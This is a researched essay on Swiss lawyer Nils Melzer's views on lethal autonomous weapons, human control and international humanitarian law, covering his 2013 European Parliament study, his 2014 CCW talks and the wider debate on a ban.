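# Nils Melzer on lethal autonomous weapons, human judgment and legal accountability

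## Nils Melzer and the debate on autonomous weapons

Nils Melzer (born 1970) is a Swiss international lawyer. Most of his work concerns the law of armed conflict, particularly whom a state may lawfully kill. In 2013 and 2014 he took part in the first international discussions of autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that protects victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, defines these as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a person activates such a weapon, which then strikes when its sensor readings match a general profile of a target. The person need not know in advance what it will hit or when.

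Melzer thought that a lawful attack by an armed drone would need a human controller for the foreseeable future. But he also thought that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves, and that existing law was adequate to govern them.

### Career

Melzer worked for the ICRC from 1999 to 2011, as a delegate in conflict areas and as a legal adviser in Geneva, according to *Nils Melzer*, his profile on the ICRC's blog. *Targeted Killing in International Law* (2008) covers the deliberate killing by states of selected people who are not in their custody. The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which he wrote for the ICRC, covers when a civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection from attack. He wrote both for soldiers and lawyers who have to decide whether the law allows an attack on a particular person, and the same question would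 arise if a machine picked out human targets.

By May 2013 Melzer was senior adviser and senior fellow at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, working on emerging security challenges, and held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy. He then advised the Swiss foreign ministry on security policy (2015–2016) and served as UN Special Rapporteur on Torture from 2016 to 2022. The public knows him best from that last post, largely because he intervened in the case of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. His known statements on autonomous weapons predate that post, and he made none of them as a UN official.

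Melzer returned to the ICRC in 2022. In February, the ICRC announced his appointment as Director of International Law, Policy and Humanitarian Diplomacy, with a seat on the Directorate, its executive body. It gives 1 July 2022 as the start of the Directorate's four-year term. The ICRC later advertised for a successor under a slightly different title, in a vacancy notice called *Director of International Law & Movement Partnerships*, with a start date in June or July 2026. Cordula Droege now holds the renamed post, according to *Cordula Droege*, a profile on the website of the Standing Commission of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (standcom.ch). That puts the end of Melzer's directorship at about the middle of 2026.

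### His statements on autonomous weapons

The record is small. In order of date, it consists of:

- May 2013: *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots* (2013), a study that the European Parliament's Subcommittee on Human Rights had requested. Melzer wrote it as an outside academic. Its disclaimer makes the opinions his sole responsibility, so it is not a position of the Parliament.
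- 14 May 2014: a talk in Geneva at the first UN expert meeting on the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists it under the title "Principle of humanity and Martens Clause". Melzer spoke as an invited expert from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.
- 15 May 2014: a second talk at the same meeting, again as an invited expert, on whether such weapons would make armed conflict more likely. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, summarises both talks.

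Melzer also co-wrote *Policy Guidance: Autonomy in Defence Systems*, which a NATO command published in 2014. Because he wrote it with others, it is weaker evidence of his own views.

The evidence for Melzer's personal views is one study and two short talks, all from a period of about a year. The study runs to some fifty pages and is mainly about remotely piloted drones, above all the American use of them to kill suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It covers autonomy in a few pages of description and a short passage on state responsibility. The talks need even more caution because the account of them comes from Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a ban. She gives each talk a single paragraph, written from notes. The phrases in quotation marks are probably Melzer's own, but Wareham chose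 what to include.

Melzer's years as an ICRC director add almost nothing to the record of his views on autonomous weapons, although the organisation was by then pressing for a treaty. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric, made that case to governments. Her *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025) recalled the appeal for new binding rules that she and the UN Secretary-General had issued in October 2023. *Interview with Nils Melzer* (Demeyere, 2024), a long interview in the ICRC's journal, covers neutrality, confidentiality and funding, but not autonomous weapons. As director of international law, Melzer presumably helped shape the ICRC's position, but that is a poor basis for saying that he had changed his mind since 2014.

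### How the UN talks began

The 2014 meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at military targets alone. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cited it as a precedent. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

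Autonomous weapons reached this forum quickly. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which Wareham describes as the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-profit body. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in the spring of 2013. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, then UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the Human Rights Council, where governments discussed the subject together for the first time. Twenty states responded, and several, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take it up. Melzer had finished his study by 3 May, nearly four weeks before that debate. He could cite *Losing Humanity*, but he had hardly any state practice or diplomatic record to work from.

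In October 2013 sixteen states supported a CCW process on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the CCW's annual meeting the next month and steered the proposal through it. On 15 November the members, any one of which could have blocked the decision, agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area.

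The mandate allowed the experts to discuss but not negotiate, and Simon-Michel was to report on the discussion under his own responsibility. Representatives of 86 governments met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Outside specialists opened each thematic session with short presentations, and delegations then commented and asked questions. Melzer shared the first legal panel with Matthew Waxman of Columbia University and Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva, and the second with Heyns and the German lawyer Thilo Marauhn. Switzerland and the ICRC made their own statements from the floor, and Melzer represented neither. The first panel did not reflect the full range of legal opinion, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out at the time that other legal experts held different views.

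### Three classes of robotic weapon

The delegates did not agree on a definition of autonomy. Melzer had adopted one the year before, similar to those used by the American and British defence ministries and Human Rights Watch. It sorts robotic weapons by how much direct control a human operator has over them.

A human operator pilots a "human-in-the-loop" weapon by remote control. The machine may navigate, detect targets or guide its munitions on its own, but it cannot attack until the operator gives the command in real time. According to Melzer, every drone in operation in 2013, including the American Predator, depended on such control.

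A "human-on-the-loop" weapon can complete the whole targeting process without a human command, while a supervisor watches in real time and can override any attack. Melzer's examples include C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. He considered it supervised only in theory, because it has just a few seconds to detect a shell, evaluate it and fire. It is therefore effective only in fully automatic mode, and the supervisor has no time for a meaningful check.

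"Human-out-of-the-loop" weapons search for, identify, select and attack targets without real-time human control. Melzer called such a weapon "automated" if it can do this only in a comparatively restricted, predefined and controlled environment, and "fully autonomous" if it can do so in an open and unpredictable one. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy introduced in the 1980s to protect ships from missiles and aircraft, comes closest to an example of an automated weapon, though Melzer did not expressly assign it to a class. The Navy describes it as searching, tracking, engaging and confirming the kill by itself. Melzer gave no example of a fully autonomous weapon. He wrote that drones that could make and carry out their own targeting decisions did not exist, and he did not expect them for several decades.

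Melzer's classes fit ways of operating a weapon better than they fit types of hardware. For example, South Korea deployed the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot, along its border with the North in 2010. The robot can spot a person up to three kilometres away by day and ask for a password. It fires when operators in a command centre authorise it to, which puts it in the first class. But it reportedly also has an automatic mode in which it can open fire without them, and switching to that mode would move it to the other end of Melzer's scale.

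Melzer's distinction between "automated" and "fully autonomous" weapons has a different weakness. It depends on which surroundings a weapon can cope with, but a commander may well use the weapon in others. A gun that is fairly safe on the open sea is still classed as automated when it fires over a town. Melzer warned that the speed of automatic defences could put civilians at risk wherever the effects were hard to control. At the 2014 meeting the ICRC went further and said that no clear line separates automated from autonomous weapons. It proposed asking instead who or what performs the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target.

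By the ICRC's definition, a C-RAM battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, even with a soldier watching the screen. Melzer meant something much narrower when he wrote that fully autonomous drones did not exist, so his statement is compatible with the view that armies had been using autonomous weapons for decades.

### The legal terms

The 2013 study has "human rights" in its title, but it judges attacks in war mainly by international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. Melzer took this approach from the International Court of Justice. Human rights law also forbids arbitrary killing in wartime, but in the Court's view IHL determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. Away from the fighting, such as in policing a crowd or a border, law enforcement standards apply. Most of the IHL rules that matter for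 autonomous weapons are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The last category causes much of the difficulty, because members of an armed group may live among civilians and dress like them, and civilians may support such a group in many ways without losing their protection from attack.

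Those who plan or carry out an attack must take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so attackers must do more when they have more time and information. A drone crew that has followed someone for days must do more to verify its target than a patrol under fire. If there is still doubt about a person, the attacker must presume that the person is protected.

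Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. According to Melzer, it depends on the military importance of the target, which can change from day to day, and someone has to make it in good faith for each case.

The Martens Clause dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference and is named after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens. Where no specific rule applies, it keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree on whether those words alone can make a weapon unlawful, and Melzer's first talk in Geneva was about this question.

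Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. In 2014 Melzer wanted governments to work out common guidance for these reviews.

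## Why Melzer required a human controller in 2013

In his 2013 study, Melzer argued that the law of hostilities makes every attack depend on certain judgements about people and circumstances, and that no drone then in service could make those judgements reliably. A person therefore had to make them, and he concluded that for the foreseeable future the lawful use of force by armed drones "will always require the direct involvement of a human controller". Despite the word "always", this conclusion depends on the technical limits of drones, which could change.

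### The judgements an attacker has to make

Before attacking, an attacker has to establish whether a person is a fighter or a civilian and what the person is doing, often from poor evidence. In the wars Melzer had in mind, against armed groups that hide among civilians, informants and rival factions also give armies false intelligence to get their enemies killed. A better camera does little to solve these problems, because it can show that a man is carrying a rifle but not whether the informant who named him had a motive to lie, such as owing him money.

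The law also gives no figure for how sure an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. It tolerates mistakes, and Melzer quoted the standard of a war crimes court after the Second World War, which excused errors "within the limits of honest judgment". The attacker's belief must be both sincere and reasonable in the circumstances, and mere suspicion is never enough. Melzer expected "a particularly high level of precaution" from drone crews, because they seldom decide under the stress of immediate combat. Software can attach a probability to an identification, but someone still has to decide whether 80 per cent leaves the kind of doubt that protects a person.

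Proportionality is even harder to reduce to a procedure, because a specialist who is a valuable target today may be a minor one after his group moves him to other work. A programmer must choose the criteria in advance, and Melzer doubted that any single set would give satisfactory results every time.

To do all this, according to Melzer, a machine would have to evaluate an extremely complex and unpredictable set of circumstances and reason its way to a conclusion that fitted its mission, the law and the humanitarian values behind the law. He thought such machines were decades away and, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, called them "hope ware". The US Air Force sounded more confident, though its timescale was similar. It estimated that by 2047 advances in artificial intelligence would let drones make combat decisions within legal limits without necessarily needing human input.

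Melzer required a human controller even where civilian harm was unlikely, such as against large military formations in a desert or at sea. A fully autonomous drone would still have to recognise medics, chaplains, and soldiers who had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight.

### Why a veto was not enough

Melzer thought it problematic in practice to rely on a supervisor who can cancel an attack to supply the missing judgement. The machine still has to identify and select the target by itself, which is just as difficult with a supervisor watching. The supervisor also usually has a few seconds or less to assess a complex decision, which is too little time to review the data behind it.

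His clearest examples were the defences against rockets and shells, such as the American C-RAM, the German NBS Mantis and Israel's Iron Dome. The British defence ministry argued that the damage C-RAM's automatic mode would prevent justified whatever collateral damage the ministry anticipated. People made this proportionality judgement once, in advance, for a whole class of engagements. Melzer did not call these systems unlawful. He demanded a human controller for armed drones, and never quite explained why the rocket defences could do without one, though a plausible reason is that an incoming shell has no civilian status to check.

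The SGR-1, the South Korean sentry robot, is a harder case because it aims at people. Its heat and motion sensors can show that someone is there, but not whether that person is a soldier, a defector or a lost farmer, none of whom is likely to know the password. An operator who has to authorise the shot can at least try to find out, whereas in automatic mode nobody checks before the robot fires.

### One strike under two kinds of control

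A hypothetical case shows the importance of time. A drone is watching a farmhouse in a district where an armed group operates. An informant has said that the man who lives in the house commands the group's mortar team.

Suppose first that a human must order the attack. The crew starts with distinction, and gives the informant's word little weight after an analyst discovers that the two families are fighting over land. For two days the crew watches the man load sacks into a truck and meet armed visitors. He may be a commander or a farmer who sells the group food. The doubt persists, so he is protected and the crew holds its fire. On the third day he drives to a ridge, sets up a mortar with two others and shells an army post. Whatever his rank, he is now taking a direct part in hostilities. As a precaution, the crew chooses the smaller of its two missiles and searches the ridge for bystanders.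 It finds two shepherds sheltering close to the mortar. The officer in charge has to weigh their probable deaths against the advantage of stopping the shelling, which is large if shells are hitting the post. But the team has begun to pack up, and in four minutes the truck will be alone on an empty road, so the officer waits and then gives the order.

The same drone could instead have software that selects targets, and a supervisor who has three seconds to stop each attack. On the first day, the software matches the truck, the visitors and the informant's report to its profile of a mortar commander. A box appears around the man and a countdown starts. The supervisor can see that the box contains a person, and perhaps that no child is standing beside him, but she cannot find out about the land dispute or what is in the sacks. The countdown also reverses the legal rule that doubt protects the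 man, because he dies if she is still unsure after three seconds. If she vetoed every case that left her unsure, she would veto nearly all of them, and the army would gain little over a system that waits for her order.

The comparison is slightly biased against the machine. If people had identified the man beforehand and the software only had to recognise a mortar in action, the three seconds would matter less. Much of the current debate is about how much of the judgement people can complete in advance.

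### Signature strikes

Melzer did not think that human control was enough to make an attack lawful. Human operators controlled every American drone in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, yet he thought that some of the reported practices might amount to war crimes. In "signature strikes", the United States reportedly attacked unidentified people because their behaviour, contacts or other characteristics suggested that they were "terrorists", "militants" or "jihadists". Melzer objected that the law of targeting does not recognise these categories. The strikes also seemed to rest on suspicion alone, in which case the law requires the attacker to presume that a person is protected.

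Melzer also objected that American officials, when counting the dead, reportedly presumed every man of fighting age near a target to be a combatant unless intelligence gathered after the attack proved otherwise. This presumption excludes most bystanders from the proportionality test. According to figures Melzer collected, the CIA carried out roughly 350 drone attacks in Pakistan between 2004 and 2012, killing between 2,000 and 3,000 people, and estimates of the civilian share ranged from 20 to 90 per cent. The CIA seemed to believe that it had killed more than 600 militants since May 2010 without harming any civilians, a count Melzer attributed to flawed criteria.

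In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, described a rigorous process that required high confidence in the identity of each target. Melzer called this process "exemplary", provided that the description was accurate, and he did not condemn the programme outright.

A signature strike is already a kind of profile matching done by humans. Software with the same profile would make the same mistakes, probably faster. A human controller was therefore necessary in Melzer's argument but far from sufficient.

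### Force outside hostilities

The farmhouse case assumed an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, or when the targeted person is not a legitimate military target, Melzer applied the stricter standards of law enforcement. Lethal force must then be strictly necessary, meaning that capture or another non-lethal response has no realistic prospect of success. The threat must already exist. Proportionality must account for harm to the targeted person as well as to bystanders, and a state may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Melzer allowed some latitude on timing for terrorist plots, where he thought the test could be whether this was the last chance to prevent the attack, even if the attack was not imminent.

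These rules apply to a sentry robot guarding a peacetime border. A person's failure to give a password would not come close to justifying a lethal shot.

Melzer returned to the same standards as UN Special Rapporteur. In *Extra-custodial use of force and the prohibition of torture*, Melzer (2017) examined force by police and other state agents against people who are not in custody, and expressly excluded combat. His statements on autonomy otherwise predate his UN post, but in this report he wrote that states must review new law enforcement technology, including "increasingly autonomous systems". He also supported a proposal for an expert group on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems. He did not say in those passages whether a human must decide to use force. But he did require constant reassessment during an operation, because force becomes unlawful as soon as it is no longer unavoidable.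 A machine using force would also have to detect when it was no longer unavoidable.

### What armies use now

Thirteen years after the study, armed forces use autonomous weapons routinely, but mostly against objects. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the usual targets are incoming missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of the weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also counts mines and certain loitering munitions, which wait over an area until a target appears, as autonomous weapons. It sees a recent trend towards looser limits on where armies use such weapons and what they target.

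Other accounts seem to contradict this. Stop Killer Robots writes in its undated *Frequently asked questions* that there are no verified reports yet of weapons that choose a target and the time and place of attack without human approval, although numerous states have deployed precursors. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also regard fully autonomous weapons as largely a thing of the future. Their model is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, finds its own targets and fires at them. The accounts seem to differ mainly in how they define autonomous weapons, because the ICRC includes even anti-missile defences on warships. There is little confirmed use of autonomous weapons in the narrower sense, which is close to Melzer's "fully autonomous".

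Armies also use AI software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, and Shany and Shereshevsky mention reports of this from Gaza and Ukraine. A human still approves the attack, so Melzer would have classed such systems as human-in-the-loop. But his objection to the hurried supervisor applies equally if the person approving the attack has no time to check the basis for the recommendation.

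The weapons in service show where armies have been willing to use autonomy, which is weak evidence of what a machine could do, so they don't prove Melzer's forecast right. Artificial intelligence has advanced so far since 2013 that his estimate of "several decades" should carry little weight today. Anyone who uses his argument now has to show that current machines still fail at the judgements he listed. The ICRC maintains that they do, saying that autonomous weapons struggle to tell civilians from combatants and to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

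### If the machines were good enough

On Melzer's 2013 reasoning, a machine that could make these judgements reliably would no longer need a human controller. He described what a competent machine would need, which suggests that he didn't rule one out. Some of his wording hints at the stronger view that no machine could ever qualify. "Good faith" is an odd thing to expect of software, and he wrote that only a human operator could carry out a proportionality assessment, but he made that remark while discussing current technology.

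Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, did treat human judgement as a matter of principle. Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, argued on its behalf that the law binds human commanders, who must therefore judge the legality of each attack themselves. Nash added that the principles of humanity require more than compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions; they call for "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". It is hard to dispute that the duty falls on the commander, but this may not rule out an autonomous weapon, because a commander who launches a well-tested one has also made a judgement, though earlier and in less detail.

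The ICRC accepts that a human can judge an attack's lawfulness in advance, but only under strict conditions. It holds that humans must make this judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, the user must assess every possible strike beforehand, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is feasible only if the area, the duration and the kinds of target are tightly limited. Advance assessment works better for a radar than for a person, whose status can change just before the strike, and nobody launching a weapon at the farmhouse could have foreseen the shepherds.

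Human Rights Watch wants human judgement to be exercised closer to the attack. In May 2025 it addressed CCW delegates who were discussing the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It conceded that control need not be absolute, but said that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it, which was Melzer's point about supervision. It added that someone must assess proportionality at the time of the specific attack, not long before. It was also wary of the argument that autonomous weapons would be safe away from civilians. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to say they would be safe against tanks in a desert, and that states then used them repeatedly in towns. This last argument is a prediction about how armies would use autonomous weapons, so it would hold even if the weapons performed perfectly in the desert.

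By November 2026 the ICRC was urging states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". People could accept this appeal and still disagree about when someone has to exercise that control.

Shany and Shereshevsky go furthest from Melzer, because they assume for the sake of argument that machines obey the law better than soldiers do. They still object to such machines because the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. They take an example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and had an enemy soldier in his sights, running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not feel like shooting him, though the shot would have been lawful. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired, and Shany and Shereshevsky fear a battlefield where armies always use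 all the force the law allows. They see the possibility that somebody may decline to shoot as part of human dignity, for both the attacker and the target.

Melzer wrote in 2013 that humanitarian law contains no express "right to kill" and merely withholds protection from certain people. He used this to argue that attackers should cause no more death than a legitimate military purpose requires, but he did not use it to argue against autonomous weapons.

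Shany and Shereshevsky admit that machines might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the loss of choice, and that engineers might build machines that sometimes hold back. Melzer's study brings out another weakness in their argument. They count a human "on the loop" as meaningful control, so a supervisor with a three-second veto could meet their definition despite having little time to reconsider. Their argument also has little relevance to a gun that shoots down mortar shells, because its targets are not people.

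The main reply to all these objections is that a more accurate weapon would kill fewer civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky cite several lawyers who make similar arguments, including Waxman and Sassòli, the other two members of Melzer's first panel in Geneva. In 2013, Waxman and Kenneth Anderson wrote that autonomous weapons might prove more discriminating than humans for some purposes. Some scholars add that the law might even require such weapons if they complied with it better than soldiers and somebody remained accountable. Soldiers can show mercy, but they also shoot out of anger and fear. Melzer's own account of the drone war partly supports this reply, since humans controlled all the attacks he criticised.

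The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) disputes this optimism, saying that new military technologies, including artificial intelligence, often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer. This describes how armies have used the technology so far and does not rule out a better weapon under stricter rules. Melzer's 2013 argument could allow such a weapon if it could also recognise a wounded soldier and hold its fire when necessary, but Nash's argument would exclude it however few civilians it killed.

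## Whether autonomous weapons are unlawful and need a new treaty

In his first talk in Geneva, on 14 May 2014, Melzer said that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal and that existing law is "adequate" to regulate their use. A year earlier he had written that a drone of that time would be a prohibited weapon if it chose its own targets. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because "inherently illegal" has a narrow legal meaning.

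According to Wareham, Melzer began by urging delegates not to get "carried away with the nightmare picture" of *The Terminator*. He saw "great military potential" in weapons that would avoid the abuses people commit out of emotion. He said the Martens Clause is not a binding rule, and that the public conscience matters ethically but does not legally bind states. He proposed that governments jointly draft guidance for Article 36 reviews and seek agreement on ethical limits.

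Wareham (2014), by contrast, spoke for the campaign at the meeting and called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In *Law and morality*, a second account of the panel, Acheson (2014) also reports the legal scholars as saying that the weapons are not "inherently illegal" and that existing law is adequate. Acheson wrote for another member of the campaign, so both accounts come from Melzer's opponents. They agree on the main claims, which are probably reported accurately, but the exact wording is less certain.

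### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

In 2013, Melzer distinguished the law of weaponry, which covers the weapon itself, from the law of targeting, which covers what people do with it. A rifle, for example, is a lawful weapon, though shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. A weapon satisfies the law of weaponry if armies can use it lawfully in the normal circumstances for which its makers designed it.

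A weapon can be unlawful in itself for three reasons. A treaty may ban it, as Protocol IV bans blinding lasers. It may cause combatants more suffering than any legitimate military aim requires. Or it may be indiscriminate, meaning that attackers cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. No treaty banned autonomy in 2013, and autonomy does not in itself add to suffering, since a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine aims it. But Melzer thought that the drones of the day would break the rule against indiscriminate weapons in a fully autonomous mode because they could not comply with the law of targeting.

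This conclusion was about particular machines, while the 2014 claim was about the whole category, which is inherently illegal only if no autonomous weapon could ever pass Melzer's test. That test depends on what a machine can do, so a better machine might pass, and he could hold both views consistently. But his emphasis had changed considerably. In Wareham's record of the talk, Melzer did not say that he thought every existing armed drone would be illegal if it picked its own targets.

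Melzer's 2013 conclusion was also stricter than some other lawyers'. He noted that William Boothby, a specialist in the law of targeting, thought autonomous drone attacks might be lawful in "certain, narrowly defined circumstances". The British delegation in Geneva similarly suggested that armies might use such a weapon where there were no civilians, under a high level of human oversight. Sweden was closer to Melzer's 2013 view, and said that humanitarian law effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for the time being.

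Without flatly contradicting the panel, the ICRC said that the presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns", and asked the speakers to make clear that "not inherently illegal" meant only "not illegal in all circumstances". Its more serious objection concerned predictability. If nobody can foresee what a weapon is likely to do, it is hard to see how a state could test it properly or verify that it complies with the law. If a weapon picks the right target 99 times out of 100 on a test range, a commander learns little from that result when the battlefield is nothing like the range.

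Even Sassòli, who sided with Melzer, called predictability imperative, and France asked how much predictability he meant. Aya Thiam Diallo, the Malian ambassador who chaired the panel, concluded that states should consider the weapons illegal if they proved unpredictable. The objection about unpredictability is probably the strongest Melzer received, because it relies only on the law he called adequate, which already treats a weapon with uncontrollable effects as indiscriminate.

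The United States asked who bears the burden of proof when someone claims a weapon is unlawful in itself. China asked how anyone could establish the legality of weapons that did not yet exist. The question gives equal reason to doubt Melzer's confidence and that of his critics.

### The Martens Clause

Several critics argued that autonomous weapons could pass these tests and still be unlawful under the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. Melzer reportedly replied that the clause is not a binding rule. That is hard to take literally, because a version of the clause appears in the first article of Additional Protocol I, which binds the states that joined. He may have meant what the American delegation said during the same session, that the clause does not prohibit any weapon and only restates that customary principles apply where no specific law exists. The Americans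 added that the law would otherwise change with every shift in public opinion, and that people often denounce new weapons. Waxman agreed that the clause imposes no additional requirements.

The ICRC answered that the clause is customary law and that the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, had found it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in technology. But the Court did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every case in that opinion, so the ICRC's example shows that the clause is law but not that it can ban a weapon by itself.

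Heyns went further, calling autonomous weapons the "exact kind of situation that the Martens Clause is designed to address". His 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, excerpted in the ICRC's online casebook, describes the clause as "a longstanding and binding rule". According to Acheson's *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, Heyns also argued in Geneva that an attack decided by a machine without human deliberation is inherently inhumane because it undermines the victim's dignity and rights to life and due process.

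Human Rights Watch made the fullest case on the clause. Replying to the panel, Docherty (2014), in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, argued that the clause applies because no specific provision covers fully autonomous weapons. She said the principle of humanity requires compassion and the ability to protect, and that robots have no compassion to restrain them from killing. On public conscience, she said the prospect of handing life-and-death decisions to machines shocks many people.

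Much of this dispute is about what "humanity" means, which neither side could settle by testing a weapon. In 2013 Melzer quoted a military definition under which the principle of humanity forbids suffering and destruction that a legitimate military purpose does not require. A machine could satisfy that definition by causing less harm than a soldier would, but it could never satisfy Docherty's, however few people it killed, because her definition requires a feeling it cannot have.

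Public conscience raises a different problem, because someone has to establish what it requires. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist on the delegation of the organisation Article 36, presented a poll of 1,000 Americans at a side event. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* reports that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, and that people with links to the armed forces opposed them more strongly than the general public. But 55 per cent in one country is a weak basis for a rule that would bind every army.

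The clause has worked better as a reason for making new law. Docherty said that concern about it largely drove the ban on blinding lasers, and Human Rights Watch (2013) had already argued that autonomous weapons raise concerns like those that justified earlier treaties. But states still wrote a protocol on lasers rather than relying on the clause. Melzer's narrow reading may therefore be right about existing law, but that would not be a reason to oppose a new treaty. His own proposal to seek consensus on ethical limits allowed that states might want to go beyond what the law already required.

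### Better reviews as the remedy

Melzer's practical proposal was guidance for Article 36 reviews. He had written in 2013 that any state planning to develop, acquire or use armed drones must conduct such a review. Australia pointed out at the meeting that two states might examine the same weapon and disagree about whether it was autonomous and how armies would use it. Common guidance would help with this problem. Waxman wanted states to share their best practices, and Switzerland and the Netherlands supported discussing transparency. The Dutch described a committee that considers ethical, technical, social and political questions as well as legal ones.

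Few states could have offered a similar description. Docherty pointed out that many states do not review weapons at all and that few, if any, conduct transparent reviews. Guidance cannot help where there is no review, and outsiders cannot check whether a state has followed it if the review is secret. Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. States also review their own weapons, and a state that has already spent heavily on a weapon has an interest in approving it.

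India gave another reason to doubt that reviews would be sufficient. States agreed on the wording of Article 36 in the 1970s, when they took a human role in the use of force for granted. The organisation Article 36 made the related point that reviewers would need a shared understanding of how much human control the law requires before they could check for it. Melzer's intergovernmental process could perhaps have produced that understanding, but only by settling the meeting's main disagreement.

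Docherty still wanted states to conduct reviews, which she thought could complement a ban by showing when a technology was about to fall under it. Under her proposal, reviewers would apply a clear rule, whereas Melzer would have had them apply general principles with better instructions.

### Whether war would become more likely

Humanitarian law governs how armies fight, so even if it is adequate, it cannot address the fear that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to start wars. Pakistan warned of a lower threshold for going to war and of "one-sided killing", and the Holy See said the weapons would make war "too easy". Austria and Germany had similar worries, according to *Humanitarian arms control*, the account of the meeting that Boulanin and Grip wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

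Melzer rejected this fear in his second talk, on 15 May. He accepted that autonomous weapons could lower the attacker's risk, but said the same of any other means of warfare. He denied that they would escalate conflicts, citing states' duties to settle disputes peacefully, comply with humanitarian law and review their weapons. He also thought that governments were unlikely to delegate a decision as delicate as the use of force, and that nobody was designing these weapons to replace the highest levels of command.

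These arguments are weak, at least in the one paragraph that survives. States had the same legal duty to keep the peace before every war since 1945, so the duty does not show that they will keep it. The point about delegation addresses the fear that a machine will start a war, but Pakistan and the Holy See feared that a president would start one more readily because none of the country's own soldiers would die.

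India replied that a few states would gain a military advantage and that it was illogical to think they would not use it. Melzer's own study gives this reply some support, since he had warned in 2013 against long-term strategies that keep a conflict at low intensity while civilians live under constant threat of drone attack. Drones made such a strategy cheap for the attacker, and weapons that need fewer operators could make it cheaper.

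His comparison with other weapons is more persuasive. States did not ban artillery, bombers or cruise missiles for letting armies attack at less risk to themselves. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons on this ground has to explain why they are different.

### From the 2013 recommendations to "adequate" law

Melzer had been more open to new rules in 2013 than his first talk suggests. He recommended that the European Union make transparency, accountability and the rule of law in new weapons technology a declared foreign policy priority. He also recommended that it start a dialogue among governments, with industry, civil society and academics taking part. The dialogue would seek consensus on the law for existing unmanned weapons and on legal or ethical limits for more autonomous ones. He wanted the EU then to work towards "a binding international agreement, or a non-binding code of conduct"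 that would restrict the development, proliferation or use of certain systems.

In its resolution of 27 February 2014 on armed drones, the European Parliament called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons that can strike without human intervention, although there was no consensus on the issue. Melzer had left open which systems states should restrict and whether the restrictions should be binding.

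Melzer's proposal in Geneva three months later closely resembles the middle step of the 2013 plan. Wareham does not record him mentioning a binding agreement. Melzer may have dropped the idea, thought it premature or run out of time, but the word "adequate" does not exclude such an agreement. In 2013 he thought the legal principles were universally recognised but their application to robotic weapons was contested, including how much autonomy the ban on indiscriminate weapons allows. New rules could settle such questions even if the principles were sound.

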